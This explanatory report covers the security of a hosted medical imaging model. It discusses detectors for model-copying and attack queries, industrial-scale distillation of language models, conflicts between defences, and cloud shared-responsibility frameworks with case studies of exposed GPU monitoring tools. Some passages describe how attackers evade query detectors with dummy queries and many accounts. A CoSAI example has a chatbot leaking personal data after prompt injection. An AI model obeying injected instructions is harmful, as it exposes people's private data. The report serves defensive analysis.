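In the procedure from ETSI's 2023 report, the application sends each query to a detector on the platform, which returns a verdict on whether the query is an attack. The detector can be a trained model. The application can wait for the verdict before passing the query to the main model, or it can answer immediately and use the verdict as a warning about that customer's later queries. Waiting blocks more attacks but delays every answer. In both cases the application has to do the blocking, so detection on the platform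 won't stop attacks if the software company ignores the verdicts.

A detector with no access to the model has to rely on the queries, the answers and the pattern they form over time. It can't use information about how the model represents an input internally, or whether the input resembles the training data. It also still depends on the kind of data. For instance, a detector for attacks on speech recognition, one of ETSI's examples, would be of little use for chest scans. The 2026 specification nevertheless calls for the service to handle many kinds of data without losing accuracy, and to add very little delay.

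The first recommendation on the list in the ETSI specification's main text is that the service should check the model's answers, so that nobody can infer sensitive data from them. But the detection engine in the advisory annex analyses only queries, and the 2023 procedure does not send it any answers, so a supplier that built exactly this engine would not meet that recommendation.

### How PRADA looks for copying

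*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), one of the methods ETSI cited in 2023, analyzes how a client's queries relate to one another, using only the queries and the model's answers.

The idea comes from geometry, where the distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The researchers expected the distances between an honest client's images to follow the same pattern. But an attacker with few real images makes new ones by altering old ones in steps of a chosen size, so the same few distances recur.

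PRADA checks each client separately:

1. When a query arrives, the model assigns it to a class, such as "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new image to the client's stored images in that class and records the smallest.
3. It stores the new image too, unless it is very close to one already stored.
4. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
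5. It calculates how well the rest fit a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

The score is the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, a standard test from the 1960s:

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted by size, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are constants based on what a normal distribution would produce. W is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one.

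The researchers tested PRADA on a model that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises German traffic signs. This table shows the results for the hardest attack to detect, which the researchers had developed themselves:

| Model | Threshold for W | False alarms | Queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 130 |
| Traffic signs | 0.87 | 0% | Missed |
| Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | Missed |
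| Traffic signs | 0.94 | 0.1% | 440 |

The last row leaves out cars that photograph the same sign repeatedly as they approach it. These cars are honest clients, but they set off many false alarms at that threshold. A hospital that sends neighbouring slices of the same CT scan might too.

Even fast detection can come after most of the copying is done. In the digit test, the attacker began with 100 real images, and a copy trained only on the model's answers to those images agreed with the original on 83% of test images. After 102,400 queries, agreement was 98%, so PRADA prevented only the last part of the copying. It protected the traffic-sign model better, because the early copy agreed with that model only 32% of the time.

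### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack around it. Security researchers usually assume such an attacker, because secrets about a widely used product tend to get out. *PRADA*'s own designers simulated one who knew even the threshold. This attacker hid the useful queries among dummy queries that made the distances look natural. *FDINet* (2023), a later detector, faced a similar test:

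| Detector and task | Useful queries | Dummy queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA, digits | 1,600 | 4,764 to 14,274 |
| PRADA, traffic signs | 6,680 | 19,986 to 41,160 |
| FDINet | 50,000 | About 126,000 to 291,000 |

These numbers are lower bounds, because the PRADA researchers chose suitable distances without making images that had them, and simple ways of making such images, such as adding random noise, failed. Still, the table shows that these defences mainly make copying more expensive. If each query cost one cent, copying the digit model undetected would cost up to about $159 instead of $16.

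An attacker can also split the queries among many accounts. PRADA examines each client separately, and the PRADA paper acknowledges that enough accounts would defeat it.

Using real images is easier still. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked a digit classifier with photographs of clothing from a public dataset. PRADA's scores for these queries were only slightly lower than for legitimate ones, because nobody had altered the images in regular steps.

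Their own detector, D-ADD, uses the features that a model's inner layers compute from an image. For each class, it stores the average and spread of the training images' features. It then compares these with the features of an account's most recent queries, allowing for general differences between honest customers' data and the training data. Mei and colleagues report much better detection than with earlier methods, without training a detector or collecting examples of attacks. But D-ADD needs the model's inner layers and statistics from its training data, so it is not the model-agnostic service ETSI describes. The software company would have to run it or hand both over. D-ADD tracks each account separately, so splitting queries among accounts should weaken it too.

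D-ADD answers suspicious queries with a random label to spoil the attacker's copy of the model. *PRADA* likewise suggests returning the second or third most likely class. This may be acceptable for a service that labels holiday photographs, but in a diagnostic service, an honest hospital whose query was wrongly flagged would receive a wrong diagnosis without warning. ChestRead should therefore refuse suspicious queries openly or pass them to a radiologist.

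Giving less detailed answers makes a model only slightly harder to copy. *PRADA* found that returning only the model's top answer, without probabilities, reduced a copy's agreement with the original by at most three percentage points. Mei and colleagues cite an attack that used only top answers and reached about 93% of the original's performance on two standard image tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, and the dummy-query results for PRADA and FDINet come from the papers that introduced those detectors. An outside attacker with more time might evade the detectors more often.

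### Copying on an industrial scale

Language models are now the main targets. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

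That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily match. The scale became visible only when somebody connected the accounts. Attackers with this many accounts could also send the dummy queries that added to the work of copying in the tests.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on such campaigns. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names six Chinese companies and says they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly routed requests across different accounts and platforms. If so, one cloud provider might see only part of a campaign, and providers would have to share information about suspicious accounts to see the rest.

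### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of queries that are malicious, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest queries that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose one query in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate queries. In a million queries, it would catch nearly all of the 10 attacks but also flag about 10,000 legitimate queries, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If an employee needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take more than 800 hours.

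Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change this. To make half the alarms real, the detector would have to flag only about one honest query in 100,000. There are two easier ways to improve the ratio:

| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, a million queries | 10 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| A second detector checks every alarm | 10 of 10 | 100 | 9% |
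| One detector judges 10,000 accounts, of which 10 are malicious | 10 of 10 | 100 | 9% |

The second row assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, an unusual but honest scan may well confuse both.

Judging accounts works better partly because malicious accounts are probably less rare than malicious queries. But an account that is tested again and again has many chances to set off a false alarm. PRADA's 0.6% in the traffic-sign test is the rate for each batch of 50 queries. If every batch carried the same independent risk, an honest client who sent 6,000 queries would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm:

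1 − (1 − 0.006)^120 ≈ 0.51

The error rate also affects the choice between blocking and warning. If ChestRead blocked every flagged query, it would refuse one legitimate scan in a hundred. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense only for verdicts with very high confidence. Lower-confidence verdicts can count towards a decision about the account.

### Do several defences work together?

The software company can also make the model harder to attack, but one defence can weaken another. In May 2026, Sharma and colleagues tested this with Landseer, a program that runs defences in different combinations and measures how each affects the others.

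The researchers started with 35 published defences, but 11 had no public code. Others worked only on tabular data or had bugs they could not fix. They integrated 11 of the 35 and tested more than 700 combinations on one small image classifier. A combination counted as conflicting if a measure such as accuracy or resistance to attack worsened by more than a set margin. They treated changes below 2% as noise.

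Earlier studies had made claims about 15 of the pairs. Landseer found conflicts in eight:

| Defence | What it does | Conflicted with |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them | Watermarks, fingerprints, explanation tools, backdoor removal after training, privacy noise added at deployment |
| Differentially private training | Adds controlled noise so that the model reveals little about any one record | Fingerprints, protection against altered inputs added after training |
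| Watermarking | Plants a hidden behaviour by which the owner can recognise a copy | Backdoor removal after training |

Fingerprints serve the same purpose as watermarks but use features a model already has. The software company may want both to protect ChestRead from altered scans and to prove that a competitor has copied it, but adversarial training against altered scans could weaken the watermark the company would need as evidence.

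Whether a defence conflicts with another can depend on when it is applied. Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors after training, but it worked better when the developer had removed suspicious data beforehand. Adding protection against altered inputs after training, instead of during it, left fingerprints intact. In some larger combinations, the order of two steps before training also mattered. Cleaning the data before adding the watermark worked better, probably because cleaning can remove the unusual images that carry the watermark.

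Defences applied before or during training interfered with other defences in more than 95% of combinations. Sharma and colleagues infer that defences applied later may be easier to combine. This is mildly encouraging for platforms, because their detectors work only after deployment, but none of the reported combinations included a detector for malicious queries.

The results contradict earlier work on three of the 15 pairs, perhaps because the studies used different versions of the defences. All the tests used one small model and one set of images. A developer can use the findings as a list of conflicts to look for, but has to test its own model.

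### Who can apply which defence?

| Attack | What the platform can do | What only the model's developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Offer a shared detector for common kinds of data | Adversarial training, and tests on altered inputs |
| Copying through answers | Limit queries, keep logs, look for linked accounts | Watermarks, and detectors that use the model's features |
| Inferring private data | Keep logs, flag repeated queries about the same record | Differentially private training |
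| Wasting energy or time | Limit the time and computing power for each query | Make the model stop sensibly when it reaches a limit |

The platform can defend best against attacks that waste resources, because it can measure how long a query occupies a GPU without understanding the query or the model. Limiting that time also works against previously unseen attacks. The limit must allow legitimate queries that need a lot of computation, so the developer should help set it.

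Query limits also take little effort to run but are easier to avoid. At 500 queries a day, one account would need almost seven months to send the 102,400 queries in the digit experiment. If 24,000 accounts shared the queries, each would send only four or five, and the attack would take a few minutes. No account would reach the 100 distances PRADA needs before it tests anything. Query limits therefore depend on making accounts hard to open in bulk, for example by checking customers' identities.

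The cloud provider often can't do that check. If the software company runs ChestRead on rented servers, the hospitals log in to the company's application, and the provider may see only one customer, the company. ETSI's procedure has no step for telling the detector who sent a query, so the application would have to pass on an account number. Otherwise, a detector like PRADA would mix all the hospitals' queries together.

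A shared detector saves each developer from building one, and the provider can improve it for everyone at once. But anyone who rents the platform can use it, including an attacker, who could open an account, submit altered scans and keep changing them until they pass. The provider can make this harder by limiting such tests and giving each tenant a slightly different detector. It should also treat hundreds of alarms from a tenant's own queries as a warning sign.

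### The cost to privacy

A detector that examines queries to ChestRead must process patients' scans and may also have to store them. In tests with 6,000 honest queries from one client, *PRADA* stored 3,374 of the digit images and 3,025 of the traffic signs, at least half in each case. For a hospital, that would create a second archive of patients' scans that could attract thieves. D-ADD stores features instead of images, which is better, but features can still reveal something about a patient.

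This also conflicts with confidential computing. If the hospital sends its scans encrypted to a TEE so that the cloud provider cannot read them, the provider's detector cannot read them either. Decrypting them outside the TEE for the detector would give up the protection the hospital is paying for.

The platform should therefore start with data other than the scans, such as each query's time, size, account and use of computing power. With this data, it can limit queries and computing power and do much of the search for linked accounts. It needs the contents of queries mainly to detect altered inputs and attempts to infer private data.

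ETSI's design gives tenants some control over this, because the detector receives only the queries that the application sends it. The software company could leave the service off, or run the detector inside the same TEE as the model and release only its alarms. The hospital could use attestation to check that the server runs this arrangement, and its contract could specify how long the detector keeps data. But a detector sealed inside one company's TEE cannot compare queries across the platform, so it would miss an attacker who spreads an attack over several companies' services.

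## What does the cloud provider owe, and what stays with the customer?

Either the medical software company or the cloud provider should limit queries to ChestRead, depending on which of them runs the software on the servers. Many other security duties are divided the same way, under what cloud companies call "shared responsibility". The provider secures the parts it controls, and the customer secures whatever it adds. The exact division depends on the kind of service, and incidents in 2026 show that either side can leave a security gap.

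### How the line moves

The hospital can use ChestRead in three ways. It can rent a bare machine and install everything above the firmware. It can upload the model to a managed platform, where the cloud provider maintains the operating system, drivers and serving software. Or it can buy a finished service and send its scans to the software company, which rents the servers. In that case the hospital has no contract with the cloud provider.

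This table shows a typical division, although contracts vary:

| Task | Bare machine | Managed platform | Finished AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the building and replace parts | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Update firmware | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Update the operating system and GPU driver | Hospital | Cloud provider | Cloud provider or software company |
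| Install and restrict monitoring tools | Hospital | Cloud provider | Cloud provider or software company |
| Update the serving software | Hospital | Cloud provider | Software company |
| Check the model's signature before loading it | Hospital | Hospital, or the platform if it offers this | Software company |
| Correct faults in the model | Software company | Software company | Software company |
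| Decide which staff may log in | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Decide which scans to send | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |

The last two rows are the same for every type of service, because only the hospital knows who its radiologists are and which scans they need read. In the middle rows, the hospital gets more control by doing more of the work. It can look up the driver version itself on a bare machine, but has to ask the provider when it uses a finished service. A hospital without engineers should not rent a bare machine just because it seems safer, since nobody else will install the updates.

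The largest cloud companies divide security duties in much the same way. Amazon distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is its job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. Customers who rent a virtual machine therefore update the operating system and set the firewall. Amazon's customer agreement also makes them responsible for configuring Amazon's services properly. Under Microsoft's data protection terms, customers are responsible for securing the components they provide or control. According to Microsoft's guidance, they are also always responsible for their data, accounts and devices.

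Microsoft also has a version of its shared responsibility model for AI, with separate layers for the platform, the application and its use. Amazon had published no AI version by May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

### CoSAI's five layers and eight roles

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers and describes eight roles within them. Two of the layers share the role for agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks.

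| Layer | Roles | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | AI system users; AI system governance | Radiologists; the managers who set the hospital's rules |
| Information | Data provider | Hospitals that supplied scans for training |
| Application | Application developer; agentic platform and framework provider | Software company; nobody, unless the product uses agents |
| Platform | AI platform provider; AI model serving; agentic platform and framework provider | Cloud provider; whoever runs the serving software; nobody, unless the product uses agents |
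| Model provider | Model provider | Software company, and the developer of its base model |

Requirements pass from the top layer to those below. For example, if the law forbids a hospital to send patients' data abroad, the hospital needs an application that complies and a platform that can keep data in one country.

CoSAI's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Using a distinction from project management, it allows several companies to be *responsible* for a component, which means doing the work, but only one to be *accountable*, which means answering for the result, including any failure.

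To show how this works, CoSAI describes a chatbot that leaks personal data from a connected database after a prompt injection. Four parties answer for different controls:

- The model provider answers for how easily the model obeys injected instructions, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider answers for isolating tenants' processes, which limits how far the damage spreads.
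- The application developer should have checked the chatbot's input and kept it away from the personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot could read and prepared for an incident.

This is more useful than looking for a single culprit, because each party learns what it has to repair. But it doesn't settle who pays, since CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts. An injured customer may also not care how the suppliers divided the work. A patient whose records leaked would probably complain to the hospital first, whichever layer had failed. In one of CoSAI's examples, a Canadian airline had to pay a passenger $812.02 because its chatbot had contradicted its policy on bereavement fares.

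### What evidence should each supplier provide?

CoSAI also lists the minimum evidence that a customer should collect from each kind of vendor:

| Vendor | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Model card, documents on training data, bias evaluations, results of attack tests, software bill of materials |
| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of penetration tests, promised response times for incidents |
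| Provider of agent software | Documents on agents' behaviour and on how people can override them, SOC 2 Type II report |
| Seller of a finished AI service | Everything above that applies to its product |

For a SOC 2 Type II report, an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. The report can show, for example, that a cloud provider removed former employees' accounts on time. It normally doesn't cover how the provider divides its GPUs among tenants, which firmware the GPUs run or whether their error correction (ECC) is on, so the hospital should ask for these details too.

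None of CoSAI's eight roles covers a maker of chips or firmware. CoSAI makes the cloud provider accountable for the computing infrastructure as a whole. This gives customers one company to contact, but that company cannot repair NVIDIA's firmware and has to ask NVIDIA to do it.

### The same companies in other schemes

The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, another industry group, catalogues security measures in 18 domains. Version 1.1, from June 2026, comes with guidance for different roles. CoSAI mainly covers who is responsible for a component, while the matrix gives more detail on what that company should do. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for an independent assessment at least once a year by people outside the teams that build and run the system.

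The guidance is less specific to each role than its title suggests. Its text on independent assessments for model providers matches the shared text for all providers word for word. A model provider still has to work out how an audit of training data should differ from an audit of an application.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began in 2023 as six general recommendations, such as extending existing security measures to AI and automating defences. They didn't divide the work among suppliers. Google later added a map of risks, including data poisoning and model theft, which assigns countermeasures to model creators, who train models, and model consumers, who build products with them. SAIF 2.0, announced in October 2025, added risks from AI agents. Google contributed data from that work to CoSAI.

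The three schemes classify the companies in the example differently:

| Company | CoSAI | AI Controls Matrix | SAIF's risk map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Model provider and application developer | Model provider and application provider | Creator, and consumer of its base model |
| Cloud provider with bare machines | AI platform provider | Cloud service provider | No separate role |
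| Cloud provider with a managed platform | AI platform provider and model serving | Cloud service provider and orchestrated service provider | No separate role |
| Hospital | AI system users and governance | AI customer | Consumer, if it builds on the model |
| NVIDIA, as a chip maker | No separate role | No separate role | No separate role |

SAIF's two roles are easy to remember but help little in a dispute between the software company and its cloud provider. CoSAI's split of the hospital into users and governance is worth copying, because a radiologist should report a strange answer but only a manager can decide which records the model may read. Because role names vary, a contract should describe each company's tasks and not just call one the "platform provider".

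### Who left NVIDIA's monitoring tool open?

The exposure of NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter in 2026 is a good test of these schemes because the chip maker, cloud providers and customers all had a part in it. Lava's researchers found this monitoring tool open on more than 2,000 servers belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

Anyone could read the tool's measurements, and on some servers a stranger could also crash it. Only the crash received a CVE number, CVE-2026-47483, with a severity score of 8.2 out of 10.

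NVIDIA's defaults contributed to both problems. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter* gives a default address that lets the tool accept connections from any network the server is on, unless a firewall blocks them. NVIDIA's *Install DCGM Exporter* explains how to add encryption and a password but leaves both optional for ordinary measurements.

There is a practical reason for this openness. One monitoring server usually collects data from many machines, and a tool that answered only its own machine would be useless to it. NVIDIA could still make the installer ask which addresses may connect. Customers, for their part, had a remedy long before Lava's scans:

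| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2024 | NVIDIA adds optional encryption and login |
| March to May 2026 | Lava scans the internet for exposed copies |
| 7 May 2026 | Version 4.8.2 turns the debugging functions off by default |
| 19 May 2026 | NVIDIA's CVE number is reserved |
| 28 July 2026 | NVIDIA publishes its security bulletin |

NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Release Notes* list the change of 7 May among ordinary improvements and do not mention that it fixed a security flaw. The date of the CVE number, from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), shows that somebody was treating the problem as a security flaw within two weeks. The bulletin came 82 days after the fix. Such a delay gives careful customers time to update before attackers learn of the flaw, but it did not help the many administrators who install only the updates marked urgent in a bulletin.

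Customers who installed the version 4.8.2 update also had to close the port, or they would still be publishing the measurements.

Customers caused some of the exposure, but it is unclear how much. They had installed all 71 exposed copies at Voltage Park, but that is less than 4% of the total. Help Net Security reports that others were on customers' machines at Lambda, Northern Data and DigitalOcean, but doesn't say how many. Voltage Park also had 672 machines exposing Node Exporter, a separate tool that reports on a server's hardware and operating system, and customers had installed it on most of them.

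A fair division of the duties would be:

| Company | Duties |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Ship the tool with debugging off, make the installer choose who may connect, and say promptly when an update fixes a security flaw |
| Cloud provider | Block such ports from the internet on new machines, look for exposed copies on its own network, warn the customers, and update any copy it installed itself |
| Customer on a bare machine | Keep the tool on a private network, turn on the login, and install updates |

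NVIDIA bears most of the blame for the debugging flaw, because the flaw was in its official version and a customer who followed the instructions had no reason to suspect it. The customer who installed the tool and controlled the firewall is mainly responsible for the open port.

The provider is still the company most likely to notice an open port, because it knows which internet addresses are its own and can scan them all at once. Otherwise, nearly 300 organisations would each have had to think of checking. Voltage Park's security team contacted the affected customers. Other providers should routinely do the same, even where their terms leave the firewall to the customer.

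In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's co-founder Yakir Kadkoda blames haste for security gaps "on both sides". He argues that providers add GPUs faster than they can secure them, and that customers often don't know what they are inheriting or exposing. The hospital might have been such a customer if it had rented a bare machine and asked a contractor to set up monitoring.

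### What the open data gave away

Even seemingly harmless measurements of temperature and load can reveal information about a company's business. Nearly 60% of the GPUs in Lava's sample were idle when the researchers looked, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. A competitor, or a customer negotiating a price, would like to know how many of a particular company's GPUs are idle.

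Lava also identified 32 NVIDIA B300s, which need an American licence for export to China, at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. It cautioned that traffic can pass through one country while the hardware is in another, and that the finding doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Reports of Lava's research give different totals for China, with 1,967 GPUs in Help Net Security and 4,724 in The Vanguard USA.

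AMD had a similar problem with its monitoring tool (AMD, 2026). One version accepted connections on every network interface by default and let a stranger change a GPU's settings, which could put it out of service. AMD fixed the tool but argued that firewalls and other network controls in modern data centres greatly reduce the practical risk. Lava's scans in the same months weaken that argument, since each exposed NVIDIA tool was on a server where such controls were missing or wrongly set. Employees of DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, reported AMD's flaw, so providers can help find chip makers' mistakes as well as their customers'.

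### Can every component have one accountable party?

CoSAI's rule works for some parts of the NVIDIA case. Only NVIDIA could change the debugging functions in its official version, and whoever installed a copy could update that copy.

Responsibility for the firewall is harder to assign because the provider and the customer both control it. The provider decides which ports are open when the customer receives the machine, and the customer can change that later. Making either one accountable for the whole firewall would excuse the other for the settings it controls. The contract can avoid this by making the provider accountable for the settings on delivery and the customer accountable for any later changes.

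A list of components may leave out the job of looking for exposed copies of a tool. Everyone could then do their listed tasks and still leave an exposed copy online for months. A contract therefore needs to list tasks as well as components, including checking for the other side's mistakes.

CoSAI doesn't follow the rule consistently either. Its table of evidence lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. Its main table labels every layer on rented infrastructure both "customer-owned", which CoSAI defines as the provider offering no default controls, and "provider-managed", which it defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. A later, more detailed table is clearer. It assigns the operating system, machine-learning frameworks and monitoring to the customer, and the computers, storage and network to the provider.

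The rule can therefore work for narrow tasks, but not for whole layers or incidents. It also needs to require that the accountable party can change what it is accountable for, a condition CoSAI doesn't state. On a managed platform, for example, a contract could make the hospital accountable for the GPU driver even though the hospital couldn't install a new one.

A contract clause such as "The provider shall install critical driver updates within seven days and tell the hospital when it has" is better than "The provider is accountable for the platform layer" because it specifies a task and a deadline. CoSAI suggests rehearsing an incident with the vendors. During the rehearsal, the hospital could ask each supplier what it would do in the first hour after a leak, and find the tasks that everybody expects someone else to perform.

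### When the provider gets its own side wrong

Moving to a managed platform relieves the hospital of many tasks, but the provider may not perform them. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tests ran from April to July 2026 on 32 clusters that the providers had supplied for a comparative rating.

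At one provider, customers shared the software that manages the cluster, and some of it was more than two years out of date. The testers used two customer accounts of their own and combined several weaknesses to run code from one account in the other's area. Another customer on that system sold public access to language models, so a similar attack could have exposed the queries of that customer's users.

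Another provider had a monitoring fault similar to the DCGM Exporter case. It collected every customer's measurements in one store and relied on the dashboard to show each customer only its own. The access key used by the testers' dashboard could read everything in the store, including data on banks, telecom companies and a national intelligence agency. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* recommends collecting GPU measurements from across a data centre and linking them to tenants, which helps with finding faults. A provider that follows this advice has to separate tenants' data in the store itself, not only in the dashboard.

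Some providers still had the Container Toolkit flaw that NVIDIA had fixed a year earlier. Where one of these providers ran containers inside virtual machines, the testers gained control of the virtual machine and did not try to go further.

By default, NVIDIA's BlueField data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, trust the administrator of the server they are in. That suits a company running its own servers. It can fail in a cloud, because a customer who rents a bare-metal server is its administrator, and the card may be enforcing the rules that separate that customer from others. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode, but the provider has to choose it. The testers checked only a handful of providers for this and found at least one machine with the link to the card open.

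Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates these providers and sells its analysis, so it benefits from attention to their failings. Most of the faults are individual cases and don't show how common such mistakes are. But the testers relied largely on published flaws and wrong settings, which an ordinary attacker could also find. Every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify it within 90 days.

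They recommend that providers join an NVIDIA programme that gives early notice of flaws, so that updates are ready when the details become public. A hospital choosing a provider could ask whether the provider belongs to the programme and how quickly it installed its last three critical updates.

### What only the operator of the data centre can do

On all three kinds of service, the hospital depends on the cloud provider's staff to guard the hardware. The attacks on memory modules showed that someone with a few minutes inside the case can defeat a TEE, and the hospital can't make up for poor physical security by changing its own settings.

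A company other than the cloud provider may control physical access to the servers. Many cloud companies rent space in another firm's data centre, and some sellers of GPU time are resellers that own no hardware. The hospital should ask who owns the building, who employs the technicians and whether the provider's audit covers both. ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, includes controls for physical entry, staff screening, suppliers and equipment disposal, but a certificate is useful only if it covers the site that holds the hospital's server.

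Permission to enter the building should not give physical access to every server. The operator can lock individual racks, require an approved repair for each visit, and later compare the door records with the list of repairs. A technician who opened rack 12 on a night when nobody had reported a fault should have to explain why. A team that doesn't carry out repairs should control the cameras and records, because technicians could otherwise delete evidence of what they did.

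**Staff vetting.** Operators can check identity, previous employment and, where the law allows, criminal records before they give anyone access. The checks should include contractors, cleaners and the chip maker's repair staff. But a background check can't show whether someone will accept a bribe next year, so limiting what one person can do is better protection. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues found that a single staff key gave full rights on every machine in the cluster, so one dishonest employee or one stolen laptop could expose them all. The provider could instead grant access to one machine for a few hours, after a colleague approves it.

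Servers need replacement parts throughout their lives, and staff often install them in a hurry because a customer is waiting. The provider should buy from the maker or an authorised distributor, compare serial numbers with the delivery papers, and install known firmware before using a part. Attestation can help with a GPU, because the chip's certificate shows who made it. Memory modules, cables and power supplies usually have no such certificate, so the provider has to rely on purchase records and inspection. It should also record which part went into which machine, so that it can find the affected servers without opening all of them if a supplier later reports a tampered batch.

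**Disposal.** Deleting a file does not remove its contents from a disk, and even overwriting the whole disk can be unreliable on solid-state drives, because old data can remain in spare memory cells that the operating system cannot address. The operator should use the drive's own erase command or destroy the encryption key, then confirm that it worked. A broken drive may not accept the command, so somebody has to shred it. If the warranty requires returning the faulty drive to the maker, a provider that handles medical data should pay to keep it.

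Like a server's disks, its DPU retains its contents after a customer leaves. The DPU stores its own operating system and firmware, and reinstalling the server's software does not replace them. Nanos and colleagues therefore advise providers to reinstall the DPU's operating system and firmware before the next customer arrives.

The hospital can ask for a certificate of destruction that lists serial numbers, but in shared cloud storage its scans may be spread over hundreds of disks that also hold other customers' data. The provider won't shred those disks when one contract ends, so the hospital depends on the destruction of its tenant key and should ask for proof.
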